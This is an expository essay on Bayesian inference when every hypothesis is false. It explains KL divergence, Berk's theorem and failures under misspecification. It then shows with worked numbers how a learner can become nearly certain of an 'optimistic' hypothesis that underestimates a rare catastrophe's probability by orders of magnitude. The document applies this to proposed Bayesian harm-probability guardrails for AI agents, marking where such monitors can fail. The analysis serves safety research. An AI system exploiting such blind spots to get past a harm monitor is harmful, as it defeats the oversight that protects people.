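# When Bayesian learning settles on the nearest wrong model: good predictions and underestimated catastrophes

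## What does it mean to learn from hypotheses that are all false?

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the data arise, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. If one of the hypotheses is true, enough data will usually single it out. Much of the theory assumes that one is true, but often none is. The learner's belief then usually concentrates on whichever false hypothesis is nearest to the truth, a result that goes back to the statistician Robert Berk (1966). A coin example can introduce most of the definitions needed to explain what "nearest" means and what such a hypothesis can get wrong.

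### Two hypotheses about a coin

A *hypothesis* here is a probability model that gives a probability to every possible observation. Suppose a learner watches a coin being flipped and considers only two hypotheses, one that the coin is fair and another that it lands heads 80% of the time. The *prior* is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, say one half each.

The coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data. For the fair coin, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. For the biased coin, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.102. We can multiply the probabilities because the tosses are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) under both hypotheses, meaning that every toss follows the same distribution and no toss affects another.

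Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the learner's probabilities over the hypotheses after seeing the data: about 38% for the fair coin and 62% for the biased one. To forecast the next toss, the learner averages the two hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior probability, rather than using only the more probable hypothesis. This gives a 69% chance of heads. The textbook name for this average is the posterior predictive distribution (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025, *The Bayesian Way*). Because of the averaging, a less probable hypothesis still affects the forecast as long as it keeps a noticeable share of the posterior.

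Now suppose that the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, so both hypotheses are false. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data favour the fair coin over the biased one by a factor of about 4,700, and the posterior probability of the fair coin is 99.98%. The learner is almost certain that the coin is fair and gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss. The error can't be seen from the posterior probabilities, because they compare the hypotheses only with one another and add up to one however bad the whole set is.

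### Measuring how false a hypothesis is

The fair coin is nearer to the truth as measured by *log loss*, the measure usually used. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. It is close to zero when the hypothesis made the outcome nearly certain, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks towards zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and an outcome given a probability of about 37% (1 divided by *e*) has a loss of one nat. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a hypothesis with a higher likelihood has a lower total log loss.

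| Hypothesis | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Average loss on the real coin | Excess over the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 60% (the truth) | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Heads 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| Heads 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.778 | 0.105 |

The last column is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence: the average extra log loss from predicting with a hypothesis instead of the truth. Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) for the probability under the hypothesis. Then

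KL(truth ‖ hypothesis) = Σ p(x) · ln [ p(x) / q(x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The *nearest hypothesis* is the one in the learner's set with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Nobody needs to know the truth to rank hypotheses this way. As Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes in a review of the field, minimising KL divergence is equivalent to minimising expected log loss, and the learner can estimate expected log loss from data.

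The divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. If the 80% coin were the real one and the 60% coin the approximation, the divergence would be 0.092 nats rather than 0.105. For Bayesian learning, the true distribution comes first and supplies the weights p(x), because the data come from the real coin.

KL divergence weights each outcome by how often it happens, so it can be small even when a hypothesis is badly wrong about a rare outcome. Suppose that the coin also lands on its edge once in 10,000 tosses, and that a third hypothesis has the right balance of heads and tails but gives the edge one chance in a million, a hundredfold underestimate. Its KL divergence is about 0.00036 nats per toss, less than a fiftieth of that of the fair-coin hypothesis, which is off by ten percentage points on heads.

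The logarithmic loss grows slowly as the probability assigned to the edge shrinks, as long as it stays above zero. Dividing that probability by another hundred adds 4.6 nats to the loss on a toss that lands on the edge, but this happens only once in 10,000 tosses, so it adds little to the average loss. If a hypothesis made the edge impossible, however, its loss would be infinite the first time the edge came up, and Jewson warns that removing a single outlying observation can greatly change what the learner infers.

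### Why the truth is usually missing

*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is in the learner's set of hypotheses and has nonzero prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about, point out that game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth". *Misspecification* means that none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Adding a 60% hypothesis to the coin learner's set would fix its misspecification, but adding more tosses would not. In simple models with a fixed number of parameters, more data gradually removes the influence of a badly chosen prior, but Jewson notes that it generally doesn't fix a set of hypotheses that leaves out the truth.

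Even when every hypothesis is false, the learner's total log loss on any sequence of observations exceeds that of any hypothesis in its set by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. The coin learner, which gave each hypothesis a prior of one half, can never fall more than 0.69 nats behind the better of the two, however many tosses it sees. Even a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can finish at most 13.8 nats ahead of the learner. The bound holds because the learner's forecast is a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, so the probability it gives to a whole sequence is at least any one hypothesis's prior times the probability that hypothesis gives to the sequence.

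That covers prediction as measured by log loss, relative to the best available hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant list several possible failures without realizability. Probabilities may not be calibrated, so events forecast at 10% need not happen a tenth of the time. Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, estimates of hidden quantities may also be bad, and the learner may misidentify what causes what. The posterior can also swing back and forth forever.

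In ordinary statistics, one should nearly always expect every hypothesis under consideration to be false. A full hypothesis consists of infinitely many probability statements, and no analyst has time to check that each one is right. A learner that models the open world is also limited by its size. It is part of the world and therefore smaller than it, so it has no room for a complete and accurate description of everything, itself included. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It represents an agent as a small program running inside a universal computer that is also its environment, and proves that such an agent is always limited relative to its surroundings, whatever its capacity.

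The true environment is harder to include among a learner's hypotheses when it contains other learners. AIXI is a theoretical agent that does Bayesian learning over every computable environment, which is about as broad a set of hypotheses as anyone has written down. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that because AIXI itself is not computable, an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside that set. Proofs that assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the set, then no longer apply. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that realizability is implausible for any system in open-ended use, since people, institutions and other AI systems are at least as complicated as the learner modeling them.

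The first of two natural replies is to make the set of hypotheses large enough to include the truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, takes this approach. The paper puts no limit on the length of a hypothesis but halves the prior for every extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down. This is mathematically sensible, but no machine can work through all those hypotheses, so a neural network has to approximate the result. It is unclear how much of the guarantee carries over to the approximation.

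The second reply is that a small learner might hold the right laws of physics and the right starting conditions, which could be quite short to write down. Demski and Garrabrant grant that this is possible. But applying Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data. If the learner cannot work out what its true hypothesis implies about tomorrow's observations, it cannot use those observations to raise that hypothesis's probability.

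These arguments show that the exact truth will be missing from the learner's hypotheses, but we can infer much less from them about how far the nearest hypothesis is from the truth. A learner that models only something narrow, such as tosses of one coin, may have a hypothesis close enough to the truth for any purpose.

### Why a near miss could matter

This matters for AI safety because some researchers want to use a Bayesian learner to prevent harm from other AI systems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking an AI's action when its *harm probability*, the probability of a harmful event in the given context, is too high. The paper derives upper bounds on the true harm probability, but they require the true hypothesis to have some prior weight. The approach is appealing partly because a Bayesian forecast averages over explanations.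 If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the forecast still reflects the danger, whereas ordinary training might settle on the harmless explanation by accident. That protection lasts only while the explanation that predicts harm keeps its share of the posterior, and in the coin example the losing hypothesis was down to 0.02% after a hundred tosses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the proposal, which withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The paper's safety result is relative to the posterior rather than to the truth. The paper accepts that misspecification can make the posterior mistaken, and it leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

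Hypotheses that are all false need not be a problem. Suppose a learner fits a curve through noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that such a learner can still recover the right curve as data accumulate. The false assumption does no damage if we only want the curve, but it might do a great deal if we want to know how often a measurement will be disastrously high, because that probability depends on the noise.

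A hypothesis has *harm blindness* (a label used here, not a standard term) if it predicts ordinary observations well but greatly underestimates the probability of harm. The hypothesis about the coin's edge was harmless because nobody is hurt when a coin lands on its edge. But a Bayesian learner ranks hypotheses by how well they predict, regardless of the size of the harm. Can the hypothesis that predicts best on average be badly wrong about the rare event that matters most?

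## Why does belief settle on the nearest false hypothesis?

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods and does not include KL divergence. Belief settles on the hypothesis nearest the truth in KL divergence because of how long products of likelihoods behave. The proof takes a few lines when there are finitely many hypotheses and the observations are independent.

### Adding up the evidence

Take two hypotheses, A and B. Their posterior odds are the posterior probability of A divided by that of B. After n observations,

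ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln [ A(xᵢ) / B(xᵢ) ],

where A(xᵢ) and B(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the i-th observation. Each observation adds one term to the sum, which is positive if A gave it the higher probability and negative if B did. The prior odds contribute a fixed amount at the start.

If the observations are i.i.d., so are the terms, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches the mean of a single term. With p(x) again standing for the true probability of x, that mean is

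Σ p(x) · ln [ A(x) / B(x) ] = KL(truth ‖ B) − KL(truth ‖ A).

When A is nearer to the truth, the mean is positive, so the log odds grow roughly in proportion to n and the odds grow exponentially. In a finite set, we can compare the nearest hypothesis with each of the others this way. If one hypothesis is strictly nearest and has nonzero prior probability, the combined posterior probability of all the others shrinks exponentially.

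For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, each head moves the log odds by 0.470 towards the 80% hypothesis, and each tail moves them by 0.916 towards the fair coin. Because a tail moves the log odds about twice as far as a head, they move towards the fair coin on average, even though heads are more common. The average is 0.085 nats per toss, the difference between the two divergences, 0.105 and 0.020. After 200 tosses the expected log odds are 16.9 in favour of the fair coin, or odds of about 22 million to one.

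| Tosses | Expected log odds for the fair coin | Corresponding odds | Chance that the data favour the 80% coin instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 68 to 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 8.5 | 4,700 to 1 | 9% |
| 200 | 16.9 | 22 million to 1 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 84.5 | 5 × 10³⁶ to 1 | 0.004% |

Luck can still reverse the result in a short run. *Likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) separates the log odds into a steady part that grows in proportion to n and a random part that grows only as the square root of n. (If the hypotheses have parameters to fit, there is also a bounded third part.) For our coin, the steady part exceeds one standard deviation of the random part after about 65 tosses.

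A prior that favors the worse hypothesis only delays the outcome. If the learner had started with odds of a million to one against the fair coin, 163 tosses would have cancelled them on average. Even a tiny gap between the hypotheses is enough. A gap of 0.001 nats per observation is hard to notice in any one forecast, but over 10,000 observations it adds up to expected log odds of 10, or about 22,000 to one.

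### Berk's theorem

A learner that allows every bias between 0 and 1 has infinitely many hypotheses. If the prior is a smooth curve over them, each individual hypothesis has zero probability, so comparing them in pairs no longer works. *Asymptotics of Posteriors and Model Selection* (2001), a chapter of MIT lecture notes, shows how to solve this problem when one hypothesis is true. The same steps work when the nearest hypothesis replaces the true one.

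We can draw a boundary around the nearest hypothesis and suppose that, in the long run, every hypothesis outside it falls behind the nearest one by at least some ε > 0 in log-likelihood per observation. We then take a smaller region inside the boundary where hypotheses fall behind by at most ε/2. If the prior gives that region any probability, then after n observations its posterior odds against everything outside the boundary grow at least as fast as a constant multiple of e^(nε/2). The posterior therefore concentrates inside the boundary, however tightly we draw it.

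Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved without assuming that any hypothesis is true that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set he named the *asymptotic carrier*. This set depends on the hypotheses, where the prior puts its weight, and the actual distribution of the observations. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that the set contains exactly the parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. There may be several such values, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed distribution over them. When one hypothesis is true, the carrier is a single point and the posterior converges to it.

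Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, proved a stronger form of concentration and described Berk's conditions as somewhat weaker and more implicit than their own. Their list gives a fair idea of what such theorems need:

- A finite number of parameters describes each hypothesis.
- All the hypotheses agree on which outcomes are possible.
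- The probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change.
- Hypotheses with very extreme parameter values fit the truth badly.
- The prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of every parameter value.

Most standard models with a fixed number of parameters meet these conditions if the true distribution is reasonably regular. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) also gave conditions under which belief converges to a single point when no hypothesis is true. He found that exponential models, a large family that includes the coin and the normal distribution, meet his conditions under mild assumptions.

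### When no fixed number of parameters is enough

Some learners fit a curve or a distribution of unrestricted shape. The probability of each bad hypothesis still shrinks exponentially relative to that of the nearest one, but there are so many bad hypotheses that some may fit the data well by luck at every stage. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem handles this with two conditions.

If two conditions hold, the posterior probability of all hypotheses further than a fixed multiple of ε from the nearest hypothesis goes to zero as the number of observations n grows. First, the prior must put a total weight of at least about e^(−nε²) on hypotheses whose divergence is close to the minimum. Second, the set of hypotheses must not be too complex. It must be possible to cover the rest of the set with no more than about e^(nε²) groups, each of which can be distinguished from the nearest hypothesis using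 the data.

This also gives a rate, because ε can shrink as data accumulate. For models with a fixed number of parameters, it can shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. For mixtures of normal curves, which can imitate many shapes, Kleijn and van der Vaart obtain a rate of (ln n)/√n. With 10,000 observations, these rates are 0.01 and 0.09, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem. The mixture result also requires the density of the nearest hypothesis to be at least some fixed fraction of the true density everywhere. This limits how far the nearest hypothesis can underestimate the true density, but the fraction can be one in a million, which allows underestimates by a factor of a million.

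When the truth is among the hypotheses, the condition on the prior is nearly enough by itself. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) recounts Lorraine Schwartz's 1964 theorem that if the prior gives weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, the posterior concentrates around the truth, at least in a weak sense of closeness. When the truth is not among the hypotheses, the corresponding condition can hold for the nearest one and the posterior can still go elsewhere, as in two examples that Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin constructed in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013).

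In one of them, the observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the nearest hypothesis spreads them evenly between 0 and 2. The prior puts its weight on a sequence of other hypotheses. Each gives slightly less than half of its probability to values between 0 and 1 and the rest to values between 1 and 1.5, with the first share approaching half along the sequence. Their divergences get arbitrarily close to the minimum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the prior satisfies the condition. But none of them resembles the nearest hypothesis, which gives a 25% chance to values above 1.5, while they all give such values no chance. Since no observation falls above 1, the data cannot correct this.

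The other example does give prior weight to hypotheses that closely resemble the nearest one, but nearly all of them make some values just below 1 impossible. The true distribution produces values so close to 1 that the data rule out these hypotheses faster than exponentially. The surviving hypotheses fit almost as well, but each puts more than half of its probability on a whole number that never comes up.

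In both examples the posterior moves towards hypotheses whose log loss is as good as the minimum, but these hypotheses differ from the nearest one outside the range of the data. Ramamoorthi and colleagues also show when the condition on the prior is enough. It is enough, for example, when the set of hypotheses is closed under mixing, meaning that any weighted average of hypotheses is also in the set. Even then, their notion of closeness ignores outcomes that have no chance of occurring.

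### Certainty without accuracy

The posterior only compares the hypotheses with one another, so near-certainty in one of them is not evidence that it is accurate. If we could add the same large amount to both divergences in the coin example, both hypotheses would be much less accurate, but the expected log odds after 200 tosses would still be 16.9.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives an example in which the error is easy to see in the data. Half of the data come from a normal distribution centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both with a variance of 1, so the combined data have a variance of 2. The learner assumes a single normal distribution with a variance of 1 and estimates its centre. It becomes certain that the centre is 0 and keeps forecasting a variance of 1, while the variance of the observed data converges to 2.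 Shalizi adds that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model with the data and notice the problem, but that Bayesian updating does not include this check.

We can still ask whether a learner's stated uncertainty about where the nearest hypothesis lies is accurate. Statisticians express such uncertainty with a *credible set*, a set of parameter values that has, say, 95% of the posterior probability. When the model is correct and smooth, the posterior approaches a narrow normal distribution as data accumulate, a result known as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. A 95% credible set then contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments, a property called *coverage*.

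Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior is still approximately normal when the model is wrong, and that it centres on a good estimate of the nearest parameter value. Its width is generally wrong because it depends only on how sharply the KL divergence rises around its minimum, while the actual scatter of the estimate also depends on how variable the real data are.

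In their example, a learner estimates an average and assumes that the data have a variance of 1. If the true variance is 9, a 95% credible interval contains the true average only 49% of the time. Coverage falls to 16% if the variance is 100 and rises to 99.99% if it is 1/4. More data do not help, because the interval and the actual scatter of the estimate shrink at the same rate. The nearest hypothesis in this example has exactly the right average, so the learner's estimate is good and only its error bars are wrong.

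### Ties

The proof for finitely many hypotheses requires one of them to be strictly nearest. If two are equally near, the log odds have no steady drift, only random movement. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biases, 20% and 80% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The log odds therefore follow a *random walk*, moving up or down by the same amount with equal probability at each toss.

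A random walk tends to wander far from its starting point, so after 10,000 tosses the learner will be more than 99% sure of one of the two coins in about 98% of runs. Which coin it favours is pure chance. With equal priors, it began by forecasting heads at 50%, which is exactly right, so learning from the data has made its forecast worse. *likelihood ratio model selection* calls this behaviour "Berk's paradox". The walk still returns to zero from time to time, so the posterior keeps switching between the two coins forever, but less and less often.

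Bunke and Milhaud worked out a case with a continuous parameter, in which each hypothesis is a normal distribution whose variance depends on its mean. Two parameter values, one positive and one negative, are tied for nearest to the truth. After many observations, the posterior is usually close to one of them, and each is equally likely. But the posterior mean keeps returning arbitrarily close to every point between the two values, and almost none of those points is a nearest hypothesis.

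Kleijn and van der Vaart call their example of a tie somewhat artificial, and they knew of no more interesting ones in the flexible models they study. Near ties are more plausible than exact ones. If the gap in divergence is small compared with 1/√n, the random part still dominates, and a learner with a posterior of 99.9% can't tell whether it reflects a real advantage or luck. *likelihood ratio model selection* argues that this does little harm to a learner that averages over its hypotheses, since it doesn't matter which of several nearly equivalent models gets the weight. That is true if the models give similar answers to the question we care about, but the 20% and 80% coins give very different forecasts even though they are equally near to a fair coin.

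Hypotheses can also tie when they assign the same probabilities to everything that occurs and differ only on outcomes with zero true probability. No observation will favor one over another, so their posterior odds never change from the prior odds.

Even without a tie, learning is slower when all the hypotheses are false. Suppose the coin in Grünwald and van Ommen's example lands heads 60% of the time, which makes the 80% hypothesis the nearer one. After 50 tosses, there is still about a 10% chance that the data don't favour it. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, that chance would be below one in 10,000.

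### Observations that depend on one another

Observations of weather, prices and conversations are not independent, so the terms in the log odds aren't either. But independence was needed only to make the average of those terms converge. In 2009 Shalizi proved a version of the theorem that assumes this convergence directly. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) summarises the result. The theorem's main requirement is *asymptotic equipartition*: each hypothesis's average log loss per observation, relative to the truth, approaches a constant. That constant replaces the KL divergence, and the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses for which it is smallest.

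Some processes don't meet this requirement. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at the start and uses it for every toss. The average log loss of a hypothesis then depends on which coin was picked, so no single number describes how far the hypothesis is from the process as a whole.

Shalizi's theorem also limits how wrong the learner's forecasts can be. The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In the long run, this distance between the learner's forecast and the best possible one is at most 2√h, where h is the smallest divergence per observation that any hypothesis can approach. If h is zero, which can happen even when no hypothesis is exactly true, the forecasts become right. For our 60% coin, the bound is 28 percentage points and the actual error is 10. Because the bound is on the absolute difference,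 it is of very little use for an event whose true probability is much smaller than the bound.

When a learner's actions influence what it observes, the nearest hypothesis depends on those actions, which in turn depend on what the learner believes. A shop, for example, learns about demand only at the prices it has tried, and the hypothesis that best fits sales at low prices may fit badly at high ones. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that their actions sometimes never converge.

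### A regression that picks the wrong model

Ties and feedback from actions are special situations, but Grünwald and van Ommen also found trouble with i.i.d. data and a unique nearest hypothesis, in one of the most common statistical methods, linear regression. Their learner models a number Y as a weighted sum of input variables plus normally distributed noise. The number of inputs that matter is unknown, so the learner averages over models that use none, the first one, the first two and so on, up to 50 in one experiment and 100 in another. Its prior gives more weight to models with few inputs. In every model, the noise has the same variance for all input values.

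That assumption is false in the simulated data. The experimenters toss a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, all the inputs and Y are zero. If it lands tails, the inputs are random, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The nearest hypothesis uses only those four inputs, with the correct weights, and its noise variance is 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. It predicts Y as well as any method could, and it also has the right expected squared error.

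The posterior nevertheless moved to models with many more inputs, whose predictions were much worse. Averaged over the first 100 observations, the learner's expected squared error was about three times that of the nearest hypothesis. The learner also underestimated its own errors. These results are averages over 30 runs. With constant noise, the same learner did very well, and allowing 100 inputs rather than 50 made almost no difference.

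The learner's log loss stayed good throughout. A Bayesian forecast can never be much worse than the best hypothesis in total log loss, but it can be better, because it averages over hypotheses and an average can be closer to the truth than any of its members. Here, the complicated models all predict a value near zero with little noise when the inputs are zero, and they disagree with one another everywhere else. Their average is therefore narrow when the inputs are zero and wide otherwise, which matches the real data better than any single model in the set can. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term *hypercompression* for a forecast that beats the best single hypothesis in log loss in this way. The models in the average get their posterior weight because they improve the combined log loss, even though each is a poor model and their averaged prediction of Y is poor too.

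This cannot happen if the set of hypotheses is closed under mixing, because the average is then itself a hypothesis. Closing the set here would mean allowing the noise to follow any mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Other changes to the prior mostly failed, although one published prior worked well until the share of easy points went up, and fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 also helped. Several standard ways of choosing a model without Bayes' rule, including some forms of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data. Grünwald and van Ommen propose giving the data less weight in the update.

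In these experiments the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited number of inputs it might never recover. They did not prove this for regression, although Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that it can happen in a more artificial classification problem. The failure does not contradict the theorems on concentration, which require stricter conditions than those that suffice when a hypothesis is true. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause trouble. The effect was smaller but still present when they replaced the exact zeros with points that varied slightly, and they leave open how often similar failures occur with real data.

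## How far wrong can the nearest hypothesis be about a rare event?

A learner that settles on the nearest hypothesis gets the smallest average log loss available in its set. That guarantee is helpful for common events but can be almost useless for rare ones. A hypothesis whose divergence from the truth is only 0.001 nats per observation can underestimate the probability of an event that happens once in 10,000 observations by a factor of 60,000. The possible error depends mainly on the ratio of the divergence to the event's true probability.

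### What one wrong probability costs

Take any event, such as a catastrophe, and write p for its true probability and q for its probability under the hypothesis. If we recorded only whether the event happened and threw away everything else, the KL divergence would be

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

kl(p, q) cannot exceed ε, the total divergence between the truth and the hypothesis. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which says that throwing away detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, apply the inequality to single events in this way and describe it as folklore. The rest of ε comes from how badly the hypothesis describes ordinary observations and the details of the catastrophes, each weighted by how often it happens. If the hypothesis is wrong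 only about the event's probability, kl(p, q) equals ε.

When q is far below p, the second term of the formula is close to −p, so the cost is about p · (ln(p/q) − 1). For p = 10⁻⁴ and q = 10⁻⁸, an underestimate by a factor of 10,000, that comes to 0.0008 nats per observation. Mistaking the 60% coin for a fair one costs about 25 times as much. Setting the cost equal to ε and solving for q gives the smallest probability the hypothesis could assign:

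q ≈ p · exp(−1 − ε/p).

The next table gives the worst possible underestimates for a hypothesis with a total divergence of 0.001 nats. The first two rows use the exact formula, because the approximation is poor when q is close to p.

| True probability of the event | ε/p | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.6-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 6-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 60,000-fold |
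| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 7 × 10⁴³-fold |

The limit becomes very weak once p falls well below ε. A divergence of 0.001 nats is very small for most prediction problems. In *seq2cause*, Math (2026) uses sequence models to work out which events cause which others, and finds that an excess loss of about 0.1 per event is already small enough for the method to work. With a divergence of 0.1 nats, the limit for an event that happens once in 1,000 observations is as weak as the one in the last row of the table.

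Pinsker's inequality, a better-known bound, limits the absolute difference between p and q to √(ε/2), which is 2.2 percentage points when ε = 0.001. Like the bound in Shalizi's theorem, it is of little use for an event that happens once in 10,000 observations.

Suppose a hypothesis gives an event probability q, and its total divergence from the truth is ε. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive the bound p ≤ (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/q) on the event's true probability p, which is loose when ε is small. For ε = 0.001 nats and q = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about one in 30. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), which studies how to find groups in networks, proves a bound that gives about one in 8,000 for the same values. The exact maximum is about one in 10,500, and lowering q to 10⁻¹⁸ would reduce it only to about one in 30,000. So even if the learner knew that the divergence was at most 0.001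 nats, a one-in-a-billion forecast would guarantee only that the event's true probability was at most about one in 10,500. The learner normally can't know this, because the data only allow it to compare the hypotheses with one another.

The harm probability that Bengio and colleagues use depends on the context, so an event that is rare overall can still be likely in the context where it matters. Suppose that one kind of context comes up once in 10,000 observations and leads to harm half the time, but the hypothesis puts the risk there at one in a million. This error increases the hypothesis's expected log loss by 6.2 nats in that context, but by only 0.0006 nats averaged over all observations. A hypothesis can therefore put a 50% risk at one in a million with little effect on its ranking, as long as the context is rare.

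### The optimistic and the cautious hypothesis

Even if a badly wrong harm probability adds little to a hypothesis's distance from the truth, that hypothesis is the nearest only if it describes something else better than its rivals do. Suppose that a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 observations and that a learner has two hypotheses, both false. The *optimistic hypothesis* describes ordinary observations better, but its harm probability is one in a billion. The *cautious hypothesis* has the correct harm probability but describes ordinary observations a little worse. Both describe the details of a catastrophe equally well.

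| | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability (truth: 10⁻⁴) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Divergence on ordinary data | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Cost of the wrong harm probability | 0.00105 | 0 |
| Total divergence | 0.00205 | 0.0030 |

The optimistic hypothesis is nearer to the truth by 0.00095 nats, even though its harm probability is 100,000 times too low. Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence theorem can be adapted to the nearest hypotheses when the truth is missing, and the nearest hypothesis here is the optimistic one.

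After 20,000 observations, the expected log odds are 19 in its favour, or about 170 million to 1. On average two of those observations are catastrophes, so the learner will probably have seen the very event that the optimistic hypothesis considers nearly impossible. We can split the log odds to see why this doesn't help:

- The ordinary observations add 0.002 nats each to the optimistic side, or 40 nats in total.
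- The optimistic hypothesis also gave a slightly higher probability to nothing going wrong. That is worth 0.0001 nats each time nothing does, or another 2 nats.
- Each catastrophe gives back ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻⁹), or 11.5 nats, so two of them give back 23.

A single catastrophe is very strong evidence for the cautious hypothesis. It multiplies the odds in its favour by 100,000. But about 5,500 uneventful observations are enough to cancel that, and on average there are 10,000 between catastrophes. (If the data leave out catastrophes altogether, even these setbacks never come.)

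After 20,000 observations, which hypothesis is ahead still depends a good deal on luck. If the ordinary observations contribute their expected amount, the optimistic hypothesis is still ahead by about 1,700 to 1 after three catastrophes instead of two, but four or more put the cautious one ahead. The chance of four or more is 14%. More data make such a reversal less likely. After 100,000 observations, it would take at least 19 catastrophes when ten are expected, and the chance of that is 0.7%. By then the learner has typically seen about ten catastrophes and is much more certain of the optimistic hypothesis, which gives them a probability of one in a billion.

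Averaging over both hypotheses offers some protection at first. The cautious hypothesis gives a harm probability 100,000 times higher, so it can dominate the averaged forecast even with a small share of the posterior. But once that share falls below one in 100,000, the optimistic hypothesis contributes more. The expected log odds reach that point after about 12,000 observations. After 20,000, if the log odds are at their expected value, the cautious hypothesis raises the forecast by less than a tenth of a percent above the optimistic hypothesis's one in a billion.

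These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from any real system. The optimistic hypothesis wins here because its advantage on ordinary data, 0.002 nats, exceeds the 0.00105 nats it loses by getting the harm probability wrong. If the catastrophe happened once in 1,000 observations, the cautious hypothesis again had the right probability, and nothing else changed, that loss would be 0.013 nats and the cautious hypothesis would win easily. It would also win in the original example if the two hypotheses described ordinary data equally well. Harm blindness therefore requires a rare event and a real, though possibly small, advantage in describing everything else.

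### Overestimating costs more than underestimating

The cautious hypothesis in the example assigns harm its true probability. A hypothesis that overestimates that probability does worse. The losses below are in nats per observation, for an event that truly happens once in 10,000 observations.

| Size of the error | Cost of overestimating | Cost of underestimating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.000031 | 0.000019 | 1.6 |
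| 10-fold | 0.00067 | 0.00014 | 4.8 |
| 100-fold | 0.0095 | 0.00036 | 26 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.105 | 0.00059 | 177 |

An overestimate takes probability away from the uneventful outcomes, which make up 9,999 of every 10,000 observations, so it is penalized slightly nearly every time. This penalty grows in proportion to q. An underestimate is penalized only when the event happens, and the penalty then grows with the logarithm of the error.

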